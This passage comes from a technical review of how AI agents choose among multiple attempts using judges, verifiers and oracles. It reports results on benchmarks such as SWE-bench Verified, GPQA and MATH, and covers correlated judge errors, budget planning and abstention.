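| Airline | 6% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Retail | 64% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Telecom | 37% | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| AppWorld, standard set | 17% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The judges rejected many correct attempts but accepted at most ten wrong ones in any set. This strictness does little harm when the agent retries only once, because a needless retry takes time but rarely replaces a good first attempt. In a separate experiment with five repeats, SelfSuite solved 89.5% of tasks and the plain agent solved 81.7%. Removing the retry erased this 7.8-point gain. Some of the gain may come from the judges' feedback rather than their ability to choose the better attempt.

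When adjusted with ten expert-labelled tasks per environment, the judges triggered retries on only 20% to 39% of tasks and raised scores by 1.0 to 4.6 points. An oracle choosing the better of the attempts would have added another 2.0 points on airline tasks, 4.3 on retail, 4.6 on telecom and 0.3 on AppWorld. Even on telecom, where the gain was largest, the judges achieved only about half of the available improvement. The available improvement could be larger than these figures show, because when the judges accept a wrong first attempt, the oracle has no second one to choose.

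With a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, the oracle's lead on telecom was 18.4 points. The judges there scored failed attempts slightly higher on average than successful ones. This was a single run, but it suggests that letting judges see the database isn't enough if they can't interpret it.

### Does more evidence make a better judge?

Three of these studies compare evaluators with and without additional evidence on the same attempts.

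| Method | Additional evidence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Final state and new checks | 24 of 36 tasks solved | 30 of 36 |
| VAGEN | Access to the computer | 78.5% of attempts judged correctly | 83.1% |
| TRACE | Links to sources in other attempts | 72.7% of questions answered correctly | 78.6% |

Results were better with more evidence in all three comparisons, but the comparisons don't isolate its effect equally well. The TRACE comparison isolates it best, because only the links change. Without them, the trained selector did worse than majority voting. VAGEN's comparison removes only the tools for operating the computer, but it measures accuracy against the benchmark's scripts, which sometimes reject correct attempts. Agent-as-a-Verifier differs from the record-only alternative in what evidence it has, how it reaches a verdict and how much computation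 it uses.

Every judge in the SelfSuite study read the database, so the study can't show what doing so contributed. It reports no reliable difference when a single general judge replaced the specialised ones.

The results don't establish a ranking of the five methods because the studies use different tasks, generators and numbers of attempts, and some measure judging accuracy while others measure success. The comparisons of inspection with record-reading also don't hold total computation fixed. An agent could make several more attempts in the time that Agent-as-a-Verifier takes to check one, and Sun and colleagues list a comparison with equal computation as future work.

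The evidence is thinnest for web browsing. None of the five studies tests selection on a benchmark for acting on websites, so the VisualWebArena experiment by Koh and colleagues remains the most direct comparison of evaluators on web tasks. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model judges often accepted failed web attempts. Inspection could help when the site keeps a record that the judge can open, such as an order page, but it is harder when the only evidence was a confirmation message that has disappeared.

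## When is the evaluator not the bottleneck?

A better evaluator helps only on tasks where the generator has produced a correct attempt, because selected success cannot exceed coverage. To find out how much it could help, researchers divide failed tasks into those with no correct attempt and those with a correct attempt that the system didn't select.

### The division depends on N

Researchers separate generation failures from selection failures by running the benchmark's success check on every attempt, including those the agent did not submit. A failed task is a generation failure if no attempt was correct. It is a selection failure if at least one was correct but the agent submitted a wrong attempt or nothing.

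The balance between the two depends heavily on the number of attempts, N. In the earlier example, the task has a solve rate of 0.2, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. The agent picks one of the accepted attempts at random and submits it.

| Attempts | Success | No correct attempt | Correct attempt passed over | Selection failures as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
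| 1 | 18% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 10 | 66% | 11% | 23% | 69% |
| 20 | 69% | 1% | 30% | 96% |

The generator and the evaluator are the same in every row, but a researcher would blame the generator for nearly all failures after one attempt and the evaluator after twenty. Yu and colleagues found mostly selection failures in beam searches with 64 candidates at every step, where there was often a correct candidate that the evaluator could reject.

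### Eight repairs by a small model

Sunkaraneni and colleagues made this division for the eight patches that GPT-5.4 nano wrote for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their selection procedure runs no code and never sees the hidden tests:

1. A critic, which is a prompted language model, reads the bug report and one patch, and says whether the patch would fix the bug without breaking anything else. The program collects five verdicts on each patch and drops any patch that gets no "yes".
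2. A comparator, GPT-5.4 nano itself, reads two of the remaining patches. It states what is probably wrong, using the bug report alone, and lists what each patch changes. It then checks whether those changes would fix the bug and whether they affect anything unrelated, and answers A, B or tie.
3. The program repeats the comparison with the patches in the opposite order. A patch wins only if the comparator prefers it in both positions, and any other result counts as a tie.
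4. Each win earns one point and a tie earns none. The agent submits the patch with the most points.

This procedure produced the 76.4% success rate given earlier, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for the oracle. The system solved 382 tasks and failed 118. On 105 of the failed tasks, it had no correct patch. On the other 13, it had a correct patch but chose an incorrect one, so a perfect evaluator would have added only those 13 tasks.

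The selector chose a correct patch on 97% of the tasks that had one, but this figure overstates its skill. On many tasks, most of the eight patches were correct. Across the whole pool, 68.4% of patches were correct, and a random choice would have succeeded on 87% of the tasks that had a correct patch.

Without the critics, increasing the number of votes per comparison from one to 15 raised the success rate only from 75.5% to 75.9%. Repeated votes cancel random errors, so the remaining selection failures probably come from mistakes that the comparator makes consistently.

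The team also applied the comparator, with three votes and no critics, to patches from other generators. The last two columns, calculated from the published success rates, divide the failures.

| Generator | Random patch | Selected patch | Oracle | No correct patch | Correct patch passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 21.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
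| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 25.2% | 13.8% |

Generation failures outnumber selection failures in every row, but the evaluator can still be poor. On Gemma's patches, the comparator recovered only 27% of the gap, while choosing the patch whose text was most similar to the others recovered 62.6%.

### Would hundreds of attempts change the result?

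A task with no correct patch among eight may be impossible for the generator, or the generator may have been unlucky. Sunkaraneni and colleagues write the share of tasks without a correct attempt as

share missed after N attempts = B + R_N

where B is the share of tasks that the generator can never solve, and R_N is the share that it could solve but has missed N times. R_N shrinks towards zero as N grows, while B stays the same. An experiment with eight attempts measures only their sum.

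Doubling the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 79.0% to 79.2%, which is one more task. Such a small gain could mean that coverage is near a permanent limit, or that the model can solve many of the remaining tasks but rarely does. If GPT-5.4 nano solves each of the 105 missed tasks once in a thousand attempts, eight more attempts would be expected to solve about one of them, as observed, and 500 attempts would solve about 40. If instead one of the 105 tasks is moderately hard and the rest are impossible, 500 attempts would still solve only one. The researchers warn against treating the levelling-off as an estimate of B.

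Other generators have gained a great deal beyond eight attempts. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, coverage on a related benchmark more than tripled over 250 attempts, though the model was much weaker.

The selector's high success rate might not hold with more attempts. If a task is first solved on the 300th attempt, the selector has to pick the one correct patch from 300. Comparing every pair would take 44,850 comparisons, up from 28 with eight attempts. Many tasks that now fail because no attempt is correct could then fail because the selector picks a wrong patch.

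### When the candidates are nearly identical

More candidates add little if they all do almost the same thing. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulated robots in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* A world action model proposes a short sequence of movements, predicts the resulting scene, and estimates the chance of success. These models aren't language-model agents, but the simulator can return to exactly the same state to try each candidate, which is rarely possible with a software agent.

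With 16 candidates from the same model, the robot's hand typically ended up within a few millimetres of the same place. The usual way to measure an oracle gap is to execute each candidate once in the simulator, let the model continue to the end of the task, and have the oracle pick the candidate whose run went best. Measured this way, success still appeared to rise from 46.1% to 58.3%.

Most of this gain was luck. Suppose two candidates are identical and each leads to success half the time, depending on later random events. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the two runs succeeds, so the oracle appears to add 25 percentage points even though neither candidate is better.

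To reduce the effect of luck, Gao and colleagues continued each candidate several times with different random seeds. They picked the candidate with the best record in three runs and scored it on a fourth. The gain was 0.9 points, compared with 10.2 points by the usual method on the same data. Three runs give only a rough ranking, so 0.9 probably understates what a better selector could gain. With 17 runs per candidate on another benchmark, they estimated that 24% to 52% of the apparent gain was real for one model, Cosmos Policy, or about four points at the upper estimate.

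This correction matters when an evaluator chooses the next action, because chance still affects everything that follows. It matters much less when the evaluator chooses among finished patches, because a correct patch stays correct after the agent submits it.

### When good alternatives exist but selectors miss them

Gao and colleagues then created candidates that really differed. They shifted the default action, the movement Cosmos Policy proposed, by up to about 10 cm in each of six directions. Choosing among these seven candidates offered a gain of 11.2 points over always taking the default. The table shows how much of this gain different selectors obtained.

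| Selector | Change in success compared with the default action |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −8.1 points |
| Model's own estimate of success | −9.6 points |
| Random shift, only when the default seems likely to fail | −4.0 points |
| Trained ranker that could also keep the default | 0 points |
| Trained ranker, only when the default seems likely to fail | +2.0 points |
| Best candidate, chosen and scored on separate runs | +11.2 points |

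The evaluator is the bottleneck here. Most shifts made the outcome worse, so a selector had to be fairly good just to match the default. The ranker in the fourth row matched the default by never choosing a shift.

The model's own estimate failed, although in other tests it distinguished situations that would end in success from those that would not with an AUC of 0.90. Its ranking of candidates within one situation was almost unrelated to their outcomes. A single AUC computed over many situations can be high despite this weakness, as can a pooled AUC for coding judges.

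The two-point gain in the fifth row is uncertain (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 7.6), and this test set had influenced the selector's design. The evidence from complete tasks is stronger. The same selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on new episodes of the tasks it had trained on. A version trained without the test tasks raised success from 62.6% to 69.8%. Both versions kept the default action unless a separate model predicted it would fail.

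Selection can also produce worse answers than a language model gives by default. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried their procedure on CommonGen, where a model must write text that includes certain concepts. The first answer succeeded 80.5% of the time and the selected answer 73.0%, because the comparator's preferences did not match the requirement to include those concepts.

### More attempts or longer attempts

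Some agents face a selection problem after only a few attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combined 496 tasks from seven benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The agents had access to the tools for all these domains at once and had to work out which ones each task needed.

In the parallel test, agents made up to four separate attempts at each task. Coverage rose by about half on average between one attempt and four. Each agent's own model then compared attempts two at a time and kept the one it judged better. Success with this method and two other selection methods lagged behind coverage, and in some cases performance fell with more attempts.

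Another of the paper's methods, self-choice, is harder to interpret. The model judges each attempt separately, and its score is the share of correct attempts it recognises as correct. Because this is a true-positive rate, a judge that accepted every attempt would score 100% but be useless for selection.

Li and colleagues also report that GPT-5 generally did worse as an outside judge than the agents' models did judging themselves. They suggest that a model can more easily assess its own way of working. But GPT-5 scored below coverage even with a single attempt, when there was nothing to choose between, apparently because it lost points for rejecting correct attempts. It may have gained none for rejecting wrong ones. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would choose worse attempts.

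The sequential test extended one attempt instead of adding others. Whenever the agent tried to finish, the program prompted it to keep working until it had used a set amount of context. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. In a follow-up with two models on coding and tool-use tasks, GPT-5 reviewed the work and the agent revised it. This raised scores, most clearly on coding, but scores still levelled off or fell later.

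The researchers think that the growing history interferes with the agent's reasoning and leads it to abandon correct answers. The agent started from scratch for each context limit, so chance also plays a part. GPT-5 gave advice but did not choose between earlier and later answers. An oracle that stopped the agent at its first correct answer would have prevented any loss from further work. The experiment therefore shows a limit of feedback, but not how much the agent's results could improve if a good evaluator decided when to stop.

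The exact point where the gains end is also hard to determine. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the paper puts the limit at 112,000 tokens because the next step, to 128,000, brought no statistically reliable improvement. That test used 189 tasks with one run each. If a fifth of the tasks changed result between 112,000 and 128,000 tokens, the test would not have detected an improvement of less than about five points.

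### When the environment limits the search

An agent can lack the tools it needs to find a correct answer. Li and colleagues describe an agent that used web search to look for a particular language model. After six turns it had found only a superficial description of the model. With access to all the tools, the agent queried the Hugging Face model library directly and retrieved the detailed record. An evaluator choosing among several web searches could not have supplied details that none of them had found.

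On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 16.2% with search tools alone to 23.1% with the full set of tools, but GPT-5 fell from 45.0% to 27.4%. The full set gave agents more ways to find an answer, but also much more to read, because its descriptions take up almost 64,000 tokens. The comparison doesn't separate these effects.

An environment can also keep N small, however good the evaluator is. For example, an agent may be unable to undo its actions on a live website, or a user's computer may run only one attempt at a time.

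These limits leave different signs in the results.

| What limits the agent | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Correct attempts are too rare | Most failed tasks have no correct attempt, and coverage rises slowly with N |
| Attempts are too alike | Coverage is lower than independent attempts with the same solve rates would give |
| The evaluator makes mistakes | Selected success is well below coverage, and a better evaluator raises it |
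| The environment restricts exploration | Coverage rises when the agent gets better tools, more permissions or a way to go back |

Eight independent attempts that each have a 20% chance of success should have an 83% chance of including a correct one. If all eight follow the same initial plan and succeed or fail together, that chance remains 20%. Several limits can apply at once, and removing one may expose another.

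### What an oracle gap cannot show

An oracle gap measures a possible benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an evaluator that achieves it. The oracle is given the correctness of each attempt, which a real evaluator has to infer from evidence.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Suppose a task has ten possible answers, one of which is wrong. Each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and nothing reveals which it is. The generator picks among all ten at random. A single attempt is correct 90% of the time, and with enough attempts an oracle almost always succeeds. But no evaluator can do better than 90%, and more attempts don't help because they contain no information about which answer is wrong. Faulty hidden tests can create a similar gap when they arbitrarily accept one valid repair and reject another.

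In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a simple program can check any plan. Using this checker to choose among five plans raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%. Language-model judges reached the same rate but used about six times as many tokens.

Most software repair lies between these cases, and we can find out how much of a gap is recoverable only by trying a better evaluator on the same attempts. In one test, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a set of patches by Qwen3.6-27B fixed and gave the comparator access to the repository. Its pairwise accuracy rose from 54% to 59%, and success rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, while the oracle stayed at 79.2%. The extra information recovered 13 of the 61 tasks that selection had been missing. The result doesn't show whether the comparator missed the other 48 because it lacked evidence it could have been given or because it misjudged the evidence it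 had.

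## What can be done about a weak evaluator?

Sometimes no better evaluator is available, or one exists but needs extra evidence that would take too many resources to collect. A developer can still run the weak evaluator several times, combine it with others, change the rule for accepting answers, or rely less on its scores to guide the search.

### When asking again helps

A language-model judge may accept an answer on one call and reject it on the next. One remedy is to call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. The effect on an answer depends on how often a single call accepts it.

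| One call accepts | Majority of 3 accepts | Majority of 9 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% | 95% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to a judge makes its usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether or not that verdict is right. If the judge accepts a wrong answer in three calls out of four, a majority vote over nine calls will accept it nearly every time.

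Iyengar works out when this hurts a search. Let T be the share of correct answers that a majority of *k* calls accepts, and F the share of wrong ones. We can then write the precision ceiling on the agent's success as

ceiling = 1 / ( 1 + (F/T) · (1 − p)/p )

where *p* is the solve rate. Extra calls therefore lower the ceiling exactly when they multiply F by more than they multiply T. A rise in F alone isn't enough. In one of Iyengar's examples, the solve rate is 0.4, and endless voting raises F from 0.47 to 0.60. If T stays at 0.9, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If voting also raises T from 0.6 to 1, the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

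To see which case applies in practice, Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to one of the eight, chosen at random.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Change in success, 4 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
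| Change in success, 16 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +3.3 points |
| Change in success, 64 attempts | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

The extra calls did not help on MATH-500, where they lowered the ceiling slightly on 61% of questions and left the average at about 72%. On GPQA, they raised the ceiling on 86% of questions.

These gains assume that extra calls don't reduce the budget for attempts. When Iyengar fixed the total budget and counted each call as equal to a new attempt, always making nine calls was worse than always making one, even on GPQA. Nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best split between attempts and calls, while one call scored 2.6 points below it.

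### Why judges make the same mistakes

The eight judges were different models, yet a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of them. A single call accepted about half of the wrong answers, so if the verdicts had been independent, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more judges.

A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their combined vote is about as informative as that of

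k / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, which makes the panel worth 2.18 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

A more varied panel of judges may not fix a weak evaluator, because different judges can share the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges compared pairs of responses, and their votes were worth only 3.51 independent ones, so unanimous approval from all ten is much weaker evidence than it looks. Shared errors remained when the model family, prompt style or training seed varied. On one dataset, judges from the same family overlapped noticeably more, but the full panel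 of ten was still worth only 3.36 independent votes.

Both papers tested judges on short items rather than on agents' attempts, so the exact numbers may not apply to agents. Calling the evaluator repeatedly can also help by breaking ties, as it did for Koh and colleagues' web agent.

### Weighting many weak evaluators

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) presents Weaver, which combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. Where a majority vote would count them all equally, Weaver gives more weight to the better ones, and it needs few labelled answers to identify them.

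Weaver first rescales every evaluator's scores to between 0 and 1. It uses correctness labels for about 1% of the questions to set thresholds that turn the scores into accept or reject votes. It drops evaluators that accept almost everything or almost nothing, then estimates the accuracy of each remaining evaluator from how often they agree with each other.

A simplified version shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose judges A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, and make independent errors. A and B will agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If *e* is twice the agreement rate minus one, then

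(2 × accuracy of A − 1)² = e(A,B) · e(A,C) / e(B,C)

The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is either 90% or 10%. The method picks 90% on the assumption that most evaluators beat chance. Weaver does the same for all pairs at once and estimates separate accuracies for correct and wrong answers.

Bayes' rule then turns the votes into a probability. If A rejects an answer that B and C accept, and the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the odds that it is correct are (80/20) × (60/40) × (10/90), or 2 to 3. Weaver would give the answer a 40% chance of being correct, although a majority vote would accept it.

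This method can be badly wrong when the judges' errors are correlated. If C copied B, the two would always agree, and the same equations would give both an estimated accuracy of 100%. A's estimate would be only 74%, even though A is the best judge of the three.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. MMLU Pro, in the last column, is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

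| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% |

Weaver recovered 75% of the gap on MATH-500, 77% on GPQA and 92% on MMLU Pro. The plain average did worse than the first answer on two of the three benchmarks, so weighting matters more than the number of evaluators. The individual evaluators differed by up to 37.5 points in how often they chose a correct answer.

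The GPQA result depended heavily on how the thresholds were set and which evaluators were dropped. Setting every threshold to 0.5 lowered success to 52.0%, and so did keeping all the evaluators. On MATH-500, the same changes left success at 88.1% and 90.4%. The best rule for dropping evaluators also differed between the two benchmarks.

This may be relevant to a puzzling result in Iyengar's reanalysis of the released data. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score worked well on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judge call on GPQA. Its success rate on GPQA, about 43%, is almost exactly that of an unselected answer, so the very highest scores there apparently carried no information about correctness.

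Iyengar does not explain the drop. Perhaps a few unreliable evaluators distorted the top scores while the rest of the ranking stayed accurate. Such mistakes also matter more on GPQA. Llama-3.1-70B answers 61% of MATH-500 questions correctly at least nine times in ten, so almost any answer chosen for those questions will be correct. It is that reliable on only 21% of GPQA questions, and on 37% of them it is right less than one time in ten. But none of this accounts for the difference between 43% and the original 72.1%. The released scores may come from different thresholds or a different set of evaluators.

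Running all the evaluators takes a lot of computation, so the Weaver team trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the combined score. The model kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation per question by about 97%. The team trained and tested it on different questions from the same benchmarks, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on unfamiliar tasks.

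Neither paper applies Weaver to agents' attempts. For coding agents, Jain and colleagues got the clearest gain from combining evaluators by using tests and a judge, which tend to fail for different reasons.

### Choosing how strict to be

A developer who can't improve the evaluator's scores can still change the threshold for accepting an answer. The best threshold depends on how many attempts the agent makes. The next table compares two thresholds on a task with a solve rate of 0.3, using the success formula for random selection among accepted attempts. The lenient threshold accepts 95% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, and the strict threshold accepts 60% and 10%.

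| Attempts | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **30%** | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | **39%** | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 44% | **49%** |
| 16 | 30% | 45% | **71%** |

The strict threshold is the worst choice when the agent has one attempt. With sixteen attempts, rejecting correct answers does little harm because more will come, and the agent gains most from rejecting wrong ones.

Iyengar found the same pattern in real attempts by the *R2E-Gym* agent at 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. Applying a threshold of 0.5 lowered the agent's success with a single attempt. A method that picked the threshold for each number of attempts used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 throughout gave results 2.6 points lower on average than the best choice for each number of attempts.

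For these patches, submitting the one with the highest score beat every threshold when the agent made two or more attempts, by 4.4 points at sixteen attempts. A threshold treats a patch that barely passes the same as one with a near-perfect score, and if no patch passes, the agent has nothing to submit. But the GPQA result shows that choosing the highest score can also work poorly, so the selection rule needs testing.

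### Measuring the evaluator before spending the budget

All these choices compete for one budget, since money spent on judge calls can't pay for attempts. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses among them with a small labelled trial:

1. Collect tasks like the ones the agent will face. Generate between 8 and 64 attempts at each, label every attempt as correct or wrong, and record the evaluator's verdicts or scores.
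2. Estimate each task's solve rate and the evaluator's error rates. With so few attempts, the raw rates are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards what is typical across tasks. If typical tasks are worth one success and three failures of prior evidence, a task with no successes in eight attempts gets a solve rate of 1/12, or 8%, instead of zero.
3. Estimate how far errors overlap, both between generators that fail on the same tasks and between repeated judge calls.
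4. List the ways to spend the budget and predict the success rate of each. If attempts and judge calls each cost one unit, 64 units buy 32 attempts with one call each, 16 attempts with three calls each, or 6 attempts with nine.
5. Use the option with the highest predicted success.
6. Repeat the trial when the generator changes.

The third step matters because assuming that errors are independent overstates the benefit of variety. On MATH, the predicted gain from mixing answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B was 5 points under this assumption, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

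Iyengar ran the trial on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested the plan on the other half. The table gives each method's average regret, the number of percentage points it fell below the best option in hindsight. The fixed rules include always using the strongest model, always making nine judge calls and always using the same threshold.

| Decision | Planner | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
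|---|---|---|---|
| Generators and attempts, MATH, simulated evaluator | 0.54 | 11.95 | 19.81 |
| The same, CodeContests, simulated evaluator | 0.82 | 0.78 | 5.31 |
| The same, CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| Attempts and judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.69 |
| Attempts and judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | 1.20 | 3.84 |
| Threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | 2.62 | 3.58 |

The planner was never far from the best option, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. Its largest advantage came on MATH, where the rule "use the strongest model" lost 12 points, mainly because the smallest budgets didn't cover a single attempt by Llama-3-70B and the rule submitted nothing. That advantage is less impressive than it looks, because a sensible developer would have switched to a model that fit the budget. With real tests on CodeContests, the planner's lead over the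 same rule was small enough to be due to chance.

The planner also has several versions, and choosing the wrong one can lose most of the benefit. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same error rates on every task had a regret of 2.36 points, hardly better than a fixed threshold. The version in the table accounts for the judge being more lenient on easy issues. When Iyengar had the method choose between the two versions automatically, regret was 0.56 points.

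The planner can choose well without accurate forecasts. If it overestimates every option by five points, it still picks the right one. On CodeContests with real tests, its worst forecasts were off by 3 to 9 points on average, depending on the budget, but its regret was at most about 1 point.

As a forecaster, it had mixed results against a power law, a simple curve fitted to the trial results and extended to more attempts.

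| Forecast | Planner's average error | Power law's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Selected success, simulated evaluator | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Selected success, SWE-bench Verified, thresholds | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Selected success, CodeContests, real tests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Selected success, SWE-bench Verified, highest score | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The curve misses the levelling-off that false positives cause, and the planner does best there. The planner does worse on coverage, which does not depend on the evaluator, and on highest-score selection, where a few extreme scores determine the outcome.

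The trial has to resemble the real work. In a test with 175 published SWE-bench systems, every method badly underestimated the newer systems when the trial used the oldest ones. The trial also needs an oracle, at least for the sample tasks. Benchmarks supply one, but for customer service or web research, people would probably have to label the attempts by hand.

### Stopping at the first accepted answer

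An agent that picks at random among accepted attempts can stop at the first accepted attempt, because further attempts don't raise the evaluator's precision. This does not apply to an agent that picks the highest-scoring attempt, because a later attempt can replace an earlier one.

Iyengar simulated early stopping on CodeContests, using the solve and error rates measured for each task. Stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as the fixed plan and cost 5% to 25% less. At the largest budget, the agent solved 15.2% of tasks for three-quarters of the money, compared with 15.3% under the fixed plan.

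The savings can go to tasks that still have no accepted answer. When the planner shared one budget across all tasks and updated its estimates after each rejection, success rose by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan. Most of that gain came from stopping early and sharing the budget, while switching generators along the way added little. The gains were small partly because most of these tasks were never solved by any generator, so moving money to them achieved nothing.

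### Submitting nothing

Early stopping saves computation but doesn't make the accepted answer any more reliable. If a wrong answer does harm, the agent may do better to submit nothing. With one point for a correct answer and a penalty of C for a wrong one, submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of being correct exceeds

C / (1 + C)

This threshold is 50% when C is 1 and 80% when C is 4. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, an answer accepted on the first attempt was correct 51% of the time, and one accepted after 19 rejections was correct 12% of the time. When C is 1, the agent should submit the first answer and withhold the second, even though both passed the same check. When C is 4, it should withhold both.

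Counting abstention as failure hides this benefit. In the SWE-bench example, a filter at 0.5 lowered single-attempt success by 7.4 points, but 67.5% of the patches submitted without it were wrong. If the filter stopped even half of those, it would be the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong patch is more than about a fifth of the value of a correct one.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, for every model they tested, false positives (programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones) were less readable as well as buggy. They more often failed to follow instructions on naming, comments and line length. A developer who bases C only on the work of fixing the bug would therefore set it too low.

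### Keeping more branches alive

In a search over unfinished attempts, one remedy is to make the evaluator's ranking less decisive. Yu and colleagues did this with the random draw described earlier, which gave each candidate a weight of

e^(score / temperature)

Selection at a low temperature nearly follows the evaluator's ranking, and raising the temperature reduces the ranking's influence almost to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, a candidate with a score of 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0.1. At a temperature of 1 it gets 2.2 times the weight, and at 10 only 1.08 times.

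They also had the generator finish each candidate once, so the same evaluator could score the finished solution without having to predict how the candidate would turn out. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each method kept at least one viable candidate than the original ranking did when the search kept eight candidates out of 64.

| Problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 | Score the finished solution |
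|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| MATH | +2.8 | +5.4 | +6.1 | +1.7 |
| MATH level 4, left out of training | +8.7 | +11.8 | +11.2 | +6.0 |
| MATH level 5, left out of training | +5.3 | +10.3 | +11.2 | +2.5 |

On the unfamiliar problems, drawing almost at random worked better than closely following the scores. On GSM8K, where the evaluator was more reliable, how much the search relied on it made little difference. Averaging the finished solution's score with the original forecast generally helped less than using the finished solution's score alone, and on MATH the average did slightly worse than the original ranking.

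The search can also keep more candidates. If 10% of all candidates are viable, even a random choice of eight will include a viable one 57% of the time, and a random choice of sixteen will do so 81% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that keeping more candidates narrowed the gap between the evaluator's choices and an oracle's, but the gap was still substantial at sixteen, the most they tried.

All these gains are in individual selections, not in problems solved. Finishing every candidate once means writing 64 extra solutions at each step, and that computation could be used for independent attempts instead. Looser pruning would probably also leave more wrong solutions at the end, when the same weak evaluator has to choose one to submit.
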